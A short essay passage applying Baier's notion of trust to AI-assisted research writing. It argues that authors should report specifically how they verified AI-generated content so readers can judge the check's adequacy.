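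Readers can therefore trust the authors in Baier's sense, even though the authors only rely on the model. Baier suggests testing a trust relationship by asking whether it would survive if each side knew what the other relies on. Suppose the authors don't look up their references because they expect the reviewers to do it, and the reviewers don't because they assume the authors already have. Neither could reasonably keep relying on the other after learning this.

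Authors can help readers apply the same test by describing their checks in detail. "The authors reviewed all AI-generated content" could mean anything from a quick read to a full second extraction. "Two people compared 300 randomly chosen values with the original papers and found no errors" lets readers judge whether the check was enough to support the paper's conclusion.
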